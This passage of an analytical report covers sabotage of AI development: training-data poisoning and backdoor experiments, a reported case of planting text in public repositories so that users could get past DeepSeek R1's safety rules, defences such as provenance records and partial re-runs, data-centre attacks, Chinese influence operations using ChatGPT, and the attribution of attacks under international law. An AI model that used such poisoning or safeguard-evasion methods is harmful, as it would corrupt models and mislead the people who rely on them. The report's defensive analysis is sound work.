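An outsider may be able to poison a model without breaking in, because developers collect much of their training text from the public web. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national centre for AI and data science) published an experiment in which a larger dataset did not weaken such an attack. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and included 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a particular phrase with gibberish. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 made models of every size respond to the phrase with gibberish, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

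The researchers chose a narrow and harmless effect, making models produce gibberish. Fortune's *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI* (2025) reports their view that this is unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models. They also said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold in much larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The largest model they tested was about a hundredth the size of a model with a trillion weights.

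The experiment also guaranteed that the bad documents reached the training data. An outsider can't guarantee that, which is why Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of poisoning a "spray and pray" operation. As a real example, they report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote.

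Filters make the attacker's job much larger, but they have to be very accurate. Banerjee and Aarne take a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens and assume that 250 documents of about 1,150 tokens each are enough to corrupt it. If a filter catches 99.9 percent of the poisoned documents, the attacker needs 1,000 times as many, or 250,000. These would still make up only about 0.0003 percent of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne see this as a sign of how good filters must be, but planting 250,000 documents unnoticed is much harder than planting 250, and would probably be too much for a lone prankster, though only an inconvenience for a state.

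The 99.9 percent figure is optimistic because it holds only if the filter works equally well on poison designed to evade it. Filters also discard good data. If this one removed 1 percent of the harmless text, the developer would lose a trillion tokens.

Some newer kinds of data poisoning are hard to detect by filtering the training data. In an experiment called Phantom Transfer, a language model failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it how the attack worked and what behaviour it would cause. Other researchers have trained backdoors into models using data that contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The models learned both by generalising from other examples.

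In a related effect, subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. This happens only if both models come from the same base model, so it mainly endangers developers that train a new model on the outputs of one of their own older models. It is of little use against a rival that distils from a different model.

Insiders have a better chance than outsiders of successfully tampering with training data. The example answers and ratings that developers use in later training are mostly private, so tampering with them usually requires inside access. An insider can also study the filters. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check these answers and ratings less carefully than text from the web.

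### The argument that integrity is neglected

Security specialists usually divide their work into confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it free from tampering) and availability (keeping systems running). According to Banerjee and Aarne, AI developers give integrity too little attention. RAND's work on model weights gave developers a framework for confidentiality, and they already have a commercial reason to maintain availability, because outages lose them money. There is no similar framework for integrity that lists the ways to tamper with a model and specifies how strong the defences should be.

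The commercial part of this argument is stronger for backdoors than for sabotage that makes a model less capable. A company with a mediocre model loses customers to its competitors, so it has a strong reason to find the cause. A backdoor may not hurt the company's business for years if the people it harms never learn the cause. Existing defences against theft also give some protection against sabotage, because controls on who can open the weights often limit who can change them.

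Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers but do not claim that a sabotage campaign is under way. They think states are unlikely to invest in degrading models at current levels of capability, because the US and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI and AI is not yet essential to weapons development. They expect this to change and want to prepare early. The assumption that there is no urgent race is open to dispute, and a government that rejected it might already think sabotage worthwhile.

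The study excludes bugs in training infrastructure, although it calls such attacks quite plausible. This is a significant gap because fast16 worked in much the same way, altering the calculation rather than the engineers' data.

### The nearest real cases

The best-known accusation of sabotage against AI training concerns a company intern and does not involve a foreign government. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed it had fired an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Posts on Chinese social media claimed he had disrupted more than 8,000 chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures greatly exaggerated and said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

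Chinese media reported that the intern was unhappy with how his team allocated computing resources. If ByteDance's account is right, one junior employee with a grievance and ordinary access could disrupt other people's experiments. But most public information about the case comes from ByteDance or anonymous posts, and ByteDance had reasons to play down the damage to its main products. The case also doesn't show that an intern could have damaged a frontier training run, because the harm was to research.

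The second case is an attack on DeepSeek's public service. On 27 January 2025, a week after it released R1, DeepSeek limited new registrations and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks". QAX, a Chinese security company, said it had seen attacks since early January, including floods of traffic and attempts to guess passwords. It told Chinese state media that the password attempts had come from IP addresses in the United States.

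An internet address identifies only the last machine an attack passed through, and attackers commonly rent or hijack machines in other countries. QAX has a commercial interest in cyber threats, and Chinese state media had a political interest in an American culprit. DeepSeek's app had also just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, so ordinary demand was straining the same servers. No public evidence suggests that the attackers reached DeepSeek's training systems, and password guessing fits account theft better than sabotage.

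No government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has sabotaged a frontier training run. Some strategists want governments to threaten such sabotage as a deterrent, but their proposals aren't evidence that it has happened. The lack of public confirmation is also weak evidence of safety, because victims may mistake successful sabotage for bad luck, and malware can go unexplained for years. According to Zetter, somebody uploaded fast16 to a public malware library in 2017, and a SentinelOne researcher found it there in 2019, but nobody published an explanation of what it did until 2026.

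Chinese developers have at least as much reason to worry about sabotage as American ones. The US and Israel built Stuxnet, and fast16 probably came from the US or an ally.

### Checking the data, the code and the calculation

#### Data provenance

To check for tampering, a developer needs a record of where each piece of training data came from, when it arrived and any changes made since. The usual method is to compute a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the data changes, and store it where the people who handle the data can't edit it. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend that two people approve any change to a dataset, and that developers plant known bad examples to check that the filters still work.

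These provenance records can prove that a document has not changed since the developer collected it, so they are a strong defence against an insider who edits the data later. They do little against someone who poisoned the public web beforehand, because they can't prove that the document was harmless when it was collected. If the developer discovers a backdoor, the records at least make it easier to trace the source and find other material from the same place.

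#### Signed code and weights

Hashes also protect finished models. If two authorised people cryptographically sign the version that passed its tests, each server can check that it has loaded that version. This stops an attacker from quietly replacing the model with a corrupted copy. It would not help if the model was corrupted before the tests, because the developer would then sign the corrupted version.

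During training the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed version to compare them against. The developer can save copies, but storage limits how many. Saving a 2 TB model after each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes, while saving it every thousandth step would take 200 TB, which a company of this size can easily afford.

#### Partial re-runs

With saved copies, the developer can repeat part of the training and check that it gets the same result. Suppose it divides a run into 1,000 segments and repeats 50 of them, chosen at random, which uses about 5 percent of the original computing. If a saboteur tampered with 100 segments, the chance of repeating at least one of them would be better than 99 percent. If the saboteur tampered with only ten, it would be about 40 percent. Re-runs are therefore much more likely to detect the sustained interference needed to degrade a model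 gradually than a brief intrusion.

Large training runs cannot yet be repeated exactly because of the same rounding differences that complicate checks on a model's replies. A careful saboteur could hide tampering among these differences. Banerjee and Aarne call for research on training that anyone can repeat exactly.

The developer also has to repeat the run on machines that the attacker hasn't reached. SentinelOne points out that checking calculations on a separate system would have exposed fast16, but the malware spread through the network so that nearby machines would produce the same wrong results. The developer should use a cluster with its own administrators and network and a clean copy of the software. Even then, a re-run detects only tampering with the calculation. If the training data are poisoned, an exact repeat will produce the same poisoned model.

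#### Hardware checks

Developers already look for faulty chips by giving them calculations with known answers. These tests would also catch crude tampering, but they would miss anything like fast16, which interfered only under very specific conditions. It is better to repeat random pieces of real work on different machines and compare the results. Symantec advises regularly listing the drivers on every computer, investigating any that are unsigned or unfamiliar, and blocking unapproved programs. This is sensible, though Symantec also recommends its own products for the job.

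#### After training

Outside testers who query a finished model are unlikely to guess the input that triggers a well-made backdoor. Researchers with access to the weights can sometimes find the backdoor by studying the model's internals. Banerjee and Aarne assume that some tampering will get through, and want developers and customers to limit what a model may do on its own and monitor it while it works. They also suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another. This would help if an attacker had compromised one company, but less if all the models had been trained on the same poisoned web pages.

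All these measures slow the work down. Signed models, two-person approval and long-term backups are probably the best ones to start with, because they are cheap and also guard against ordinary mistakes. The backups need to go back a long way, since yesterday's copy is useless if a developer discovers that someone has been tampering with a run for a month.

### How cheap is an attack on a data centre?

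In a report published in April 2025, the consultancy Gladstone AI put the cost of an attack that could paralyse a data centre at less than $20,000. According to TIME, which saw a redacted version, a successful attack could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. The redaction was responsible, but it prevents outsiders from checking how likely the attack is to succeed or what the price includes.

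An attack on a California substation suggests that saboteurs could damage electrical equipment cheaply but would find it harder to cause a lasting shutdown. In April 2013 gunmen fired rifles at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, disabling 17 transformers and causing about $15 million of damage. They have never been publicly identified. The utility company rerouted electricity to avoid a major blackout and had the substation working again in about a month. A data centre with a second power supply might withstand a similar attack quite well, but one that depended on a single substation might not.

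Long outages are still plausible. Replacements for large transformers and cooling equipment can take many months to arrive. Half a year after the first Iranian strikes, AWS still could not restore parts of its Gulf operations, though those strikes cost far more than $20,000.

The exact price of an attack would matter less to a state than whether it would work and whether investigators would trace it. At $50 billion per gigawatt and a working life of five years, a one-gigawatt site costs about $10 billion a year, so six months of lost use would be worth around $5 billion. Even if reconnaissance, training and access raised the attacker's costs a thousandfold to $20 million, the attack would be cheap compared with the harm. Gladstone AI is probably right that data centres are vulnerable to inexpensive attacks, but its figure doesn't show that an attacker could expect to shut one down for months.

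#### Chips and other equipment from abroad

A saboteur could also tamper with equipment before it reaches the developer. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published by journalists in 2014 described NSA staff intercepting network equipment in transit and installing surveillance tools in it. The purpose was spying, but anyone with the same access may also be able to introduce faults.

Accusations about particular products are much harder to prove. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on server boards made by the US company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chips it sold to Chinese customers. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote off switches. Each accusation also gave buyers in the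 accuser's country a reason to choose domestic products.

A developer can buy critical equipment from more than one supplier, keep the controls for power and cooling off the internet, and stock the parts that take longest to replace. It can't take apart every chip, so it should also test a sample of new machines before connecting them to the rest.

Spare capacity protects against every cause of a halt, including accidents, but it is expensive. At $50 billion per gigawatt, a developer with one gigawatt of computing would have to spend $10 billion to keep an extra 0.2 gigawatts idle. The developer can instead decide in advance which experiments or customer services it would pause to keep an important training run going. The run can move to another site only if that site has compatible chips and a recent copy of the model, which needs the same protection from theft as the original.

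## Judging covert influence campaigns against AI companies

A state that wants a rival to have fewer data centres could try to turn voters against them before construction starts. In June 2026, Republican leaders of a House committee cited an estimate that opposition campaigns had delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*. Chinese operators have posed as Americans to join the debate. Developers and investors may therefore be tempted to treat their real critics as foreign agents, despite poor evidence that they are.

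### Two groups of ChatGPT accounts

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published on 10 June, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. The accounts were active in late 2025 and early 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026). The users in both groups wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and hid their locations with VPNs, because OpenAI does not allow access from China.

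OpenAI called the first cluster "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators asked ChatGPT for short English comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. For one batch, they used a regional newspaper's genuine report on capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. Accounts that were probably fake then posted these on X with links to real news. The operators also targeted Chinese people abroad and asked for insults against the dissident Li Ying, which ChatGPT refused to write.

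These operators had ChatGPT edit their work reports, which revealed a lot about them. One report, a plan for Facebook, recommended believable personas with everyday lives, paid advertising, backup accounts, and enough separation between accounts that Facebook would not notice the coordination. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that works for provincial governments. It did not say that any of those governments had ordered the posts about data centres. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), from a hawkish Washington think tank, describes the operators as working "on behalf of Beijing", which is more than OpenAI claimed.

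The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", attacked US tariffs and technology policy. The operators told ChatGPT to draw President Trump in the cartoons and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. They also asked for posts in Italian, Japanese and the Traditional Chinese used in Taiwan. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for commenters who flood a platform.

OpenAI was less sure who ran these accounts. The operators used the vocabulary of China's police, for example in requests to assess the risk from protests and petitioners, but a contractor with a police client might write the same way. OpenAI thought the accounts probably supported the Chinese Communist Party's interests, but could not establish who employed the operators. The Chinese embassy said it was unfamiliar with the research and opposed "groundless attacks or smears", according to StratNews Global's *China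 Used ChatGPT to Target Trump Tariffs, Says OpenAI*.

#### The claims of stolen data

From late 2025, another set of X accounts claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI says this was entirely false. None of these accounts appeared to post text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI linked them to "Tech and Tariffs" through their behaviour on X. They repeatedly reposted that cluster's posts, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them all without OpenAI's involvement.

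This is fairly good evidence of a single network, although two customers who rented fake accounts from the same supplier might leave similar traces. OpenAI is also judging an accusation against itself. A real customer whose password was stolen could post much the same complaint, so the complaint alone should never count as evidence that its author is fake.

### How far the posts travelled

The Breakout Scale grades an influence operation by how far its material spreads. Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's report, devised it in 2020, before he joined the company.

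| Category | How far the material has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people who repeat it |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

OpenAI placed "Tech and Tariffs" in Category 1. The posts it found were all on one platform, most drew little or no engagement, and no genuine account with a large audience repeated the story about stolen data. OpenAI did not rate "Data Center Bandwagon" in its report, but CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the two campaigns received a 1 and a 2. A 2 would suit "Data Center Bandwagon", because its operators posted on several platforms and OpenAI usually describes Category 2 as activity on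 multiple platforms that gets little or no engagement.

A Russian operation that OpenAI calls "Dark Clark" got much further. OpenAI gave it a 5, its highest rating for any campaign it has disrupted, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. The operators controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper, relays an NBC report that the group spread a fake recording about a plan to cut off La Paz's water, which the Bolivian government had to deny. A similar operation against data centres might set up an American research institute and hire sincere environmentalists. It would be far harder to spot than a fake account with no followers.

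The scale measures how far a message spreads, not how many people it persuades. OpenAI can most easily see operators who use ChatGPT, but it reports that China's strategy for covert influence campaigns emphasises Chinese models run on operators' own machines, so the campaigns it catches may be the careless ones.

Weak results don't necessarily discourage operators. In an Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed alongside "Dark Clark", internal reports seem to have inflated the results with misleading calculations. A Chinese contractor has the same incentive to impress its clients, so it may keep posting even if nobody reads the posts.

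### X's 200 accounts

In August 2026, X said it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Of these, 200 (0.1 percent) had posted about AI and energy policy. The accounts shown in Tom's Hardware's *X busts 200,000-strong Chinese bot farm* had names like Thomas Jackson and Patricia Robinson, and shared local news about rising electricity prices with angry comments or AI-generated pictures.

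X named no operator and did not explain how it had traced the accounts to China, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. It also gave no figures for the posts' reach and did not say what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. If most of them promoted cryptocurrency, for example, the farm may have been a commercial service with one customer interested in data centres. TechRadar reports that X suspended the accounts that broke its rules, while Axios said it was unclear what X would do about them.

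X's finding may also overlap with OpenAI's. According to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*, X's samples show illustrations OpenAI had already published in June. Both sets of posts used news about the prices a grid operator pays for capacity. X may have found another part of "Data Center Bandwagon", in which case the two announcements describe one campaign.

### The rare-earths precedent

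OpenAI compares these campaigns with an earlier one against Lynas Rare Earths, an Australian company that planned a processing plant in Texas. In 2022 a pro-China network known as Spamouflage or Dragonbridge used fake accounts, some posing as worried Texans, to attack the project. It then attacked Appia, a Canadian company, and USA Rare Earth after announcements of new production in North America. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and Mandiant, a US security company, concluded that the network wanted to damage competitors to China's dominant rare-earths industry.

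The rare earths precedent makes it plausible that Chinese operators would attack a private company over a factory or data centre, but it is less useful as evidence of who ordered the 2025 posts. OpenAI notes that both campaigns followed Chinese plans that prioritised the targeted industry, but those plans cover so many industries that almost any targeted company would fit. The motive is also a little different, because China was protecting a lead in rare earths, whereas it is trying to catch up in AI.

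### Why most of the opposition is home-grown

American opposition to data centres is far too widespread for the known fake accounts to explain. A Gallup poll found that 71 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities, according to NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. University of Pennsylvania surveys found that opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49 percent in February and March 2026 to 61 percent in early August. That 12-point rise represents about 32 million American adults, so each of the 200 known fake accounts on X would have had to convert about 160,000 people to produce it.

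People object more to a data centre near home than to data centres in general, as they often do with power stations and motorways. In a YouGov survey reported by Axios, 47 percent said new data centres were bad for the country and 24 percent said they were good. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* cites a survey of 15 countries in which support for data centres was lowest in the United States. The United States also has more data centres than any other country, which could explain the low support without foreign targeting.

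Opponents come from both parties. Jim Prosser, a Silicon Valley communications consultant, told Axios that if Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, agree on something, it is "probably not a Chinese psyop".

Researchers who look for foreign campaigns have mostly found little. Darren Linvill, who co-leads a group at Clemson University that tracks them, told NPR, "We haven't found much." He can't rule out secret payments to influencers, but he sees no need for them because real people are already making the argument. Graphika, a company that maps social media, had followed the subject for a year when WIRED asked about it in June. It said Americans were leading the debate and, with two possible exceptions, it had seen no organised foreign campaign.

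One exception was a network of AI-generated commentators that sometimes mentioned US technology companies. Graphika's *Pundit by Prompt* describes what may be the same network, with over 300 accounts and other assets, some of which attracted real subscribers. The other exception was a group of Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that posted AI-generated pictures opposing data centres and may have existed only to earn money. The security company Alethea traced similar pages, with names like "Life in Texas", to Bangladesh, according to a New York Times report relayed in HotNews.ro's *China și Rusia au pornit în SUA o campanie de ură anti-AI*. 404 Media's *AI Grifters Are Making Anti Data Center Slop With AI* also treats such posts as a business.

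Fulde-Hardy (2026), in *#PuppetMaster*, traced Facebook accounts used by Spamouflage to a seller in Bangladesh. The same seller could also supply people who want advertising revenue, so an address in Bangladesh doesn't show whether an account is being used for propaganda or for profit.

Alethea also warned that Russian, Chinese and, to a lesser extent, Iranian state media were exploiting the controversy. Linvill thinks Chinese state media care much more about promoting China's own data centres. Both could be right. But a state broadcaster that publishes under its own name is not running a covert operation, and American newspapers have covered many of the same subjects.

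#### The accusations in Utah

The Canadian investor Kevin O'Leary is backing Stratos, a data centre project in Utah that originally spanned about 40,000 acres. After local opposition grew, he said his team had found two Chinese "cells" in the state. He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a non-profit group, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy for Democratic candidates. Both denied the accusation. The non-profit's communications director said O'Leary had claimed that the group was receiving millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. NPR found that the group's revenue in 2024 was about $200,000, in line with the previous decade.

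O'Leary also used a graphic from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, whose report alleged that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and US leftists were working together against data centres. NPR found little direct evidence in the report. The president of Utah's Senate had concerns of his own about Stratos, and O'Leary agreed to cut the project to a quarter of its size.

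### Who benefits from each story

OpenAI needs enormous data centres, so it gains if the public associates opposition to them with Beijing. But Nimmo told reporters that the debate already existed and that he saw no sign that the operation had succeeded. These are OpenAI's most credible statements because they go against its interest. The link to a contractor is harder to check because only OpenAI has the prompts and the work reports.

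X belongs to Elon Musk, whose AI business relies on data centres. X can see login records that outside researchers can't, so its finding could be well founded, but it has published little evidence beyond a few samples. O'Leary has the most direct interest, since a foreign plot would conveniently explain local opposition to his Utah project.

Chinese state media have made a counter-accusation in People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives*, which retells a WIRED investigation into Build American AI, a non-profit linked to a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A marketing firm working for the group offered influencers about $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat, and some did not disclose who was paying. People's Daily calls this an extension of official US policy but offers no evidence that the government ran it.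 FDD likewise attributes a private contractor's work to a national government, but with somewhat more evidence, since the contractor in the OpenAI case had government clients.

The Midas Project, an American watchdog, claims that more than 80 right-wing influencers were probably paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Most did not disclose any payment, according to Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China*. One post that was labelled as advertising named Build American AI, a political fund from which OpenAI has distanced itself. Without a state behind them, these campaigns are not sub-threshold operations, but they make the industry's complaints about fake grassroots movements harder to take seriously.

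### Propaganda written for chatbots

Operators can also try to influence an AI model's answers by publishing a false story on many websites. They hope that developers will collect the story as training text or that a chatbot will retrieve it in a web search. Getting the story into training text is data poisoning without a hidden trigger.

The best-known example is the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Russian websites that published some 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to NewsGuard, a US company that rates news sites. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their replies. But researchers writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that August tested four chatbots and found that only 5 percent of replies repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to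 Pravda sites. These references appeared mostly where reliable sources were scarce, so the researchers attributed them to gaps in the available information and found little support for the idea that Russia had successfully groomed the models.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard's prompts included some from an imaginary user who wanted help spreading the falsehood. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells its ratings to technology companies. Neither group could inspect the training data, so a chatbot that repeated a Pravda story may have just found it online rather than learned it in training. That would be easier to fix, because a developer can exclude a website from search results within a day, while a falsehood learned in training may persist until the next round of training. Both studies tested chatbots from 2025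 on stories about Russia's interests, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone could get a current model to spread falsehoods about its own developer.

### Separating covert coordination from lawful dissent

Investigators often divide evidence into actors, behaviour and content, the ABC framework that appears in Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*. A developer investigating its critics should put content last. Thousands of people may believe that data centres raise electricity bills, and some of the fake accounts linked to accurate news reports to support that claim.

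1. Look for false identities. A pseudonym is not enough, because many honest people use one. An operator in China who claims to be a mother or a clerk in the United States is lying about who is speaking.
2. Test whether the accounts work together, using several kinds of evidence that don't depend on one another.
3. Rule out a commercial motive, such as advertising revenue or the sale of accounts.
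4. Judge separately whether a state is responsible, and give that conclusion its own level of confidence. A contractor's list of government clients does not show which client, if any, paid for a particular campaign.
5. Keep the operators apart from the people whose posts they share.
6. Measure the reach among real users before deciding how publicly to respond.

An investigator is most likely to accuse an innocent person at the second step, because most of the usual signs also fit ordinary campaigners.

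| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Many accounts post the same slogan or cartoon | A campaign group gave its members a template | The accounts have invented biographies, or one operator made all the images |
| New accounts with few followers | Residents joined to oppose a local project | The accounts date from the same few weeks and mostly repost one another |
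| Chinese-style punctuation in English posts | The writer is a Chinese American | The writer claims a background that other evidence contradicts |
| Administrators in another country | Someone runs the page for advertising money | A state body sent payments or instructions |
| A foreign donor | A lawful gift towards general work | Records tie the money to a hidden campaign |

Some of these signs come from Graphika's *The #Americans*, a study of Spamouflage-linked accounts that posed as US voters before the 2026 midterm elections. The operators typed the full-width punctuation used in Chinese text, and most of their engagement came from accounts in their own network. But they also used an established Philippine culture account with more than 200,000 followers, so an investigator who looked only for new and unpopular accounts would have missed that one. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication,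 Less Slop* reports that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts increasingly behave like people. The company has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells detection, but the claim fits Graphika's findings.

The fifth step protects people who have done nothing wrong. After X's announcement, a publisher whose material the accounts had promoted said that it had no relationship with them, according to the Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*. The publisher had no way to stop them from sharing its work. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) showed in an experiment that anyone can buy fake engagement. A developer's supporter could therefore buy a local activist a few hundred fake followers that appear to be Chinese, then accuse her of being part of a Chinese campaign.

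Alliance for a Better Utah has sued on behalf of five residents near the Stratos site, who say that nobody consulted them adequately. They are real people pursuing their own interests in open court, and they would remain lawful opponents even if every account in X's bot farm shared their complaint. "Data Center Bandwagon" fails the first two tests because its operators invented American personas and planned how to hide the coordination between accounts.

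### What a company should disclose

A company that accuses a foreign network should publish enough for outsiders to check the accusation, including the number of accounts and posts, the dates, representative examples, the engagement from real users and the reasons for linking the accounts. OpenAI gave examples and reasons and was frank about what it did not know, but it gave no totals for either cluster. X gave totals and examples but almost none of its reasoning.

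Some evidence is too sensitive to publish, such as login records or a detection method that operators could evade if they knew about it. The company can let independent researchers examine this evidence in confidence, preferably before the announcement and with the freedom to publish a different conclusion. The announcement should not name real people whose posts the network shared, and the company should warn them privately.

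An AI company that reports a covert influence campaign should state its own stake in the debate next to the finding, including any data centres it wants to build and any political groups it or its executives fund. If it pays influencers, it should say so and require them to label the posts. It should also say that an argument isn't false just because a foreign campaign uses it. Residents will still want to know what a data centre would do to their electricity bills.

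## Establishing who is responsible for an attack

OpenAI traced the posts about data centres to a social media team at a Chinese contractor, but it did not say who had ordered them. A full attribution has to establish which machines and accounts carried out an attack, which people or organisation used them, and whether a state is responsible for their actions. Each finding depends on the one before, so confidence falls with each step. For example, an investigator might be 95 percent sure of the machines, 80 percent sure which organisation used them, and 50 percent sure that a state directed that organisation. If each estimate assumes the earlier findings are right, the full attribution has a 38 percent chance of being correct.

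Experts no longer think attribution is hopeless. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan argue that "attribution is what states make of it", and reject the common view that it is a technical problem with a yes-or-no solution. In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff calls the work tedious but says that states have got better at it, often with help from private companies, and have identified the source of much of the significant cyber activity.

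### The evidence and how attackers fake it

Server logs and account records show which machines an attacker used. They record internet addresses, times, payment methods and software. Malware also often contains the address of the server that controls it. But attackers can use other people's machines. In 2019 British and US agencies reported that Turla, a group widely linked to Russian intelligence, had used an Iranian group's tools and servers. An investigator who traced those servers correctly could still have blamed the wrong country.

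To identify the people behind an attack, investigators look for habits and mistakes. Operators reuse code, work regular hours, write in their own language and sometimes log in to a personal account from a work machine. These clues can mislead. Beijing shares a time zone with Singapore, Manila and Perth, and anyone can copy code. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and part of it appeared to match a North Korean group's work. Researchers found that somebody had forged the match, and the US later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

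Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Some of the usual clues will probably get weaker, because a model can write fluent English for an operator who doesn't speak it and produce new code for every target. But an operator who uses another company's model leaves records with that company, as the contractor's staff did with ChatGPT.

The best evidence of a state's involvement is an order, a contract, a payment or an intercepted conversation. Investigators rarely get any of these, so they often fall back on motive, which is more useful in cases of coercion than of theft. A state that sabotages a training run to force a concession has to make its demand known, and the demand suggests who is behind the attack. A thief doesn't have to demand anything, and many governments and competitors would like a frontier model, so motive does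 little to narrow the list of suspects.

Sometimes identifying the people who carried out an attack is enough to establish which state is responsible. In 2014 the US charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and their army positions tied the alleged hacking to the Chinese state. Attacks by private contractors are harder to link to a state, and there are more of these contractors now. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at SentinelOne, says the number of companies that offer niche offensive services has exploded over the past decade, according to *Atac cibernetic masiv în SUA*, a news report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3.

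### When a state answers for someone else's act

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its articles on state responsibility. They are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Three of them matter most here:

- Article 4 makes a state responsible for its organs, such as its army, police, courts and ministries.
- Article 5 covers a person or company that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, while acting in that capacity.
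- Article 8 covers anyone who is in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

A state is responsible for the actions of its organs even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. If a unit of an intelligence service stole model weights against instructions, the state would still be responsible.

Article 5 probably covers few AI companies. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which critics often cite, obliges organisations to assist intelligence work, but a duty to help the government is different from a power to act as the government. Nor is the law evidence that officials asked for help in any particular case. A private company with legal authority to carry out police surveillance would come closer to being covered, though only while doing that work.

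Most accusations against AI companies and hacking contractors therefore depend on Article 8. In a study of how it applies to cyber operations, the legal scholar Mačák argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate standards. The Commission's commentary also treats any one of them as enough, provided it relates to the wrongful act itself. State ownership alone is not enough, because under the commentary a state-owned company is presumed to act for itself unless it was exercising public powers or the state used its ownership or control to achieve a particular result.

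#### Effective control and overall control

Courts have disagreed about how much control is necessary. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, considered whether the US was responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels it had financed, trained and equipped to fight Nicaragua's government. The court held that heavy subsidies, and even general control over a force that depended on the US, did not make the US responsible. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the US had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened.

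In 1999 appeals judges at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. They held that "overall control" of an organised group was enough. A state has overall control if it helps plan and supervise the group's operations in addition to financing and equipping it. The judges reasoned that governments could otherwise escape responsibility by having private individuals do what officials are not allowed to do.

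The ICJ rejected that reasoning in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It accepted that overall control might be a suitable test of whether a war is international, but said that using it to determine state responsibility "stretches too far, almost to breaking point" the necessary connection between the state and the act. The ICJ's view carries more weight because the court rules on the responsibility of states, whereas the tribunal tried individuals.

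Suppose a security ministry funds a hacking company, chooses the industries it should target and reviews its results every month. The company then breaks into an AI developer on its own initiative. The state would probably be responsible for the break-in under the overall control test. Under the effective control test, it would be responsible only if the ministry had ordered or controlled that particular operation. Critics object that the stricter test encourages governments to avoid directing their proxies closely. It probably does, but the looser test could make a government responsible for crimes it neither ordered nor wanted.

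### What public accusations claim

| Accusation | What it says about the state | What the law would still require |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, CISA and FBI on six Chinese AI companies, September 2026 | The Chinese government probably knew | Evidence of instructions, direction or control |
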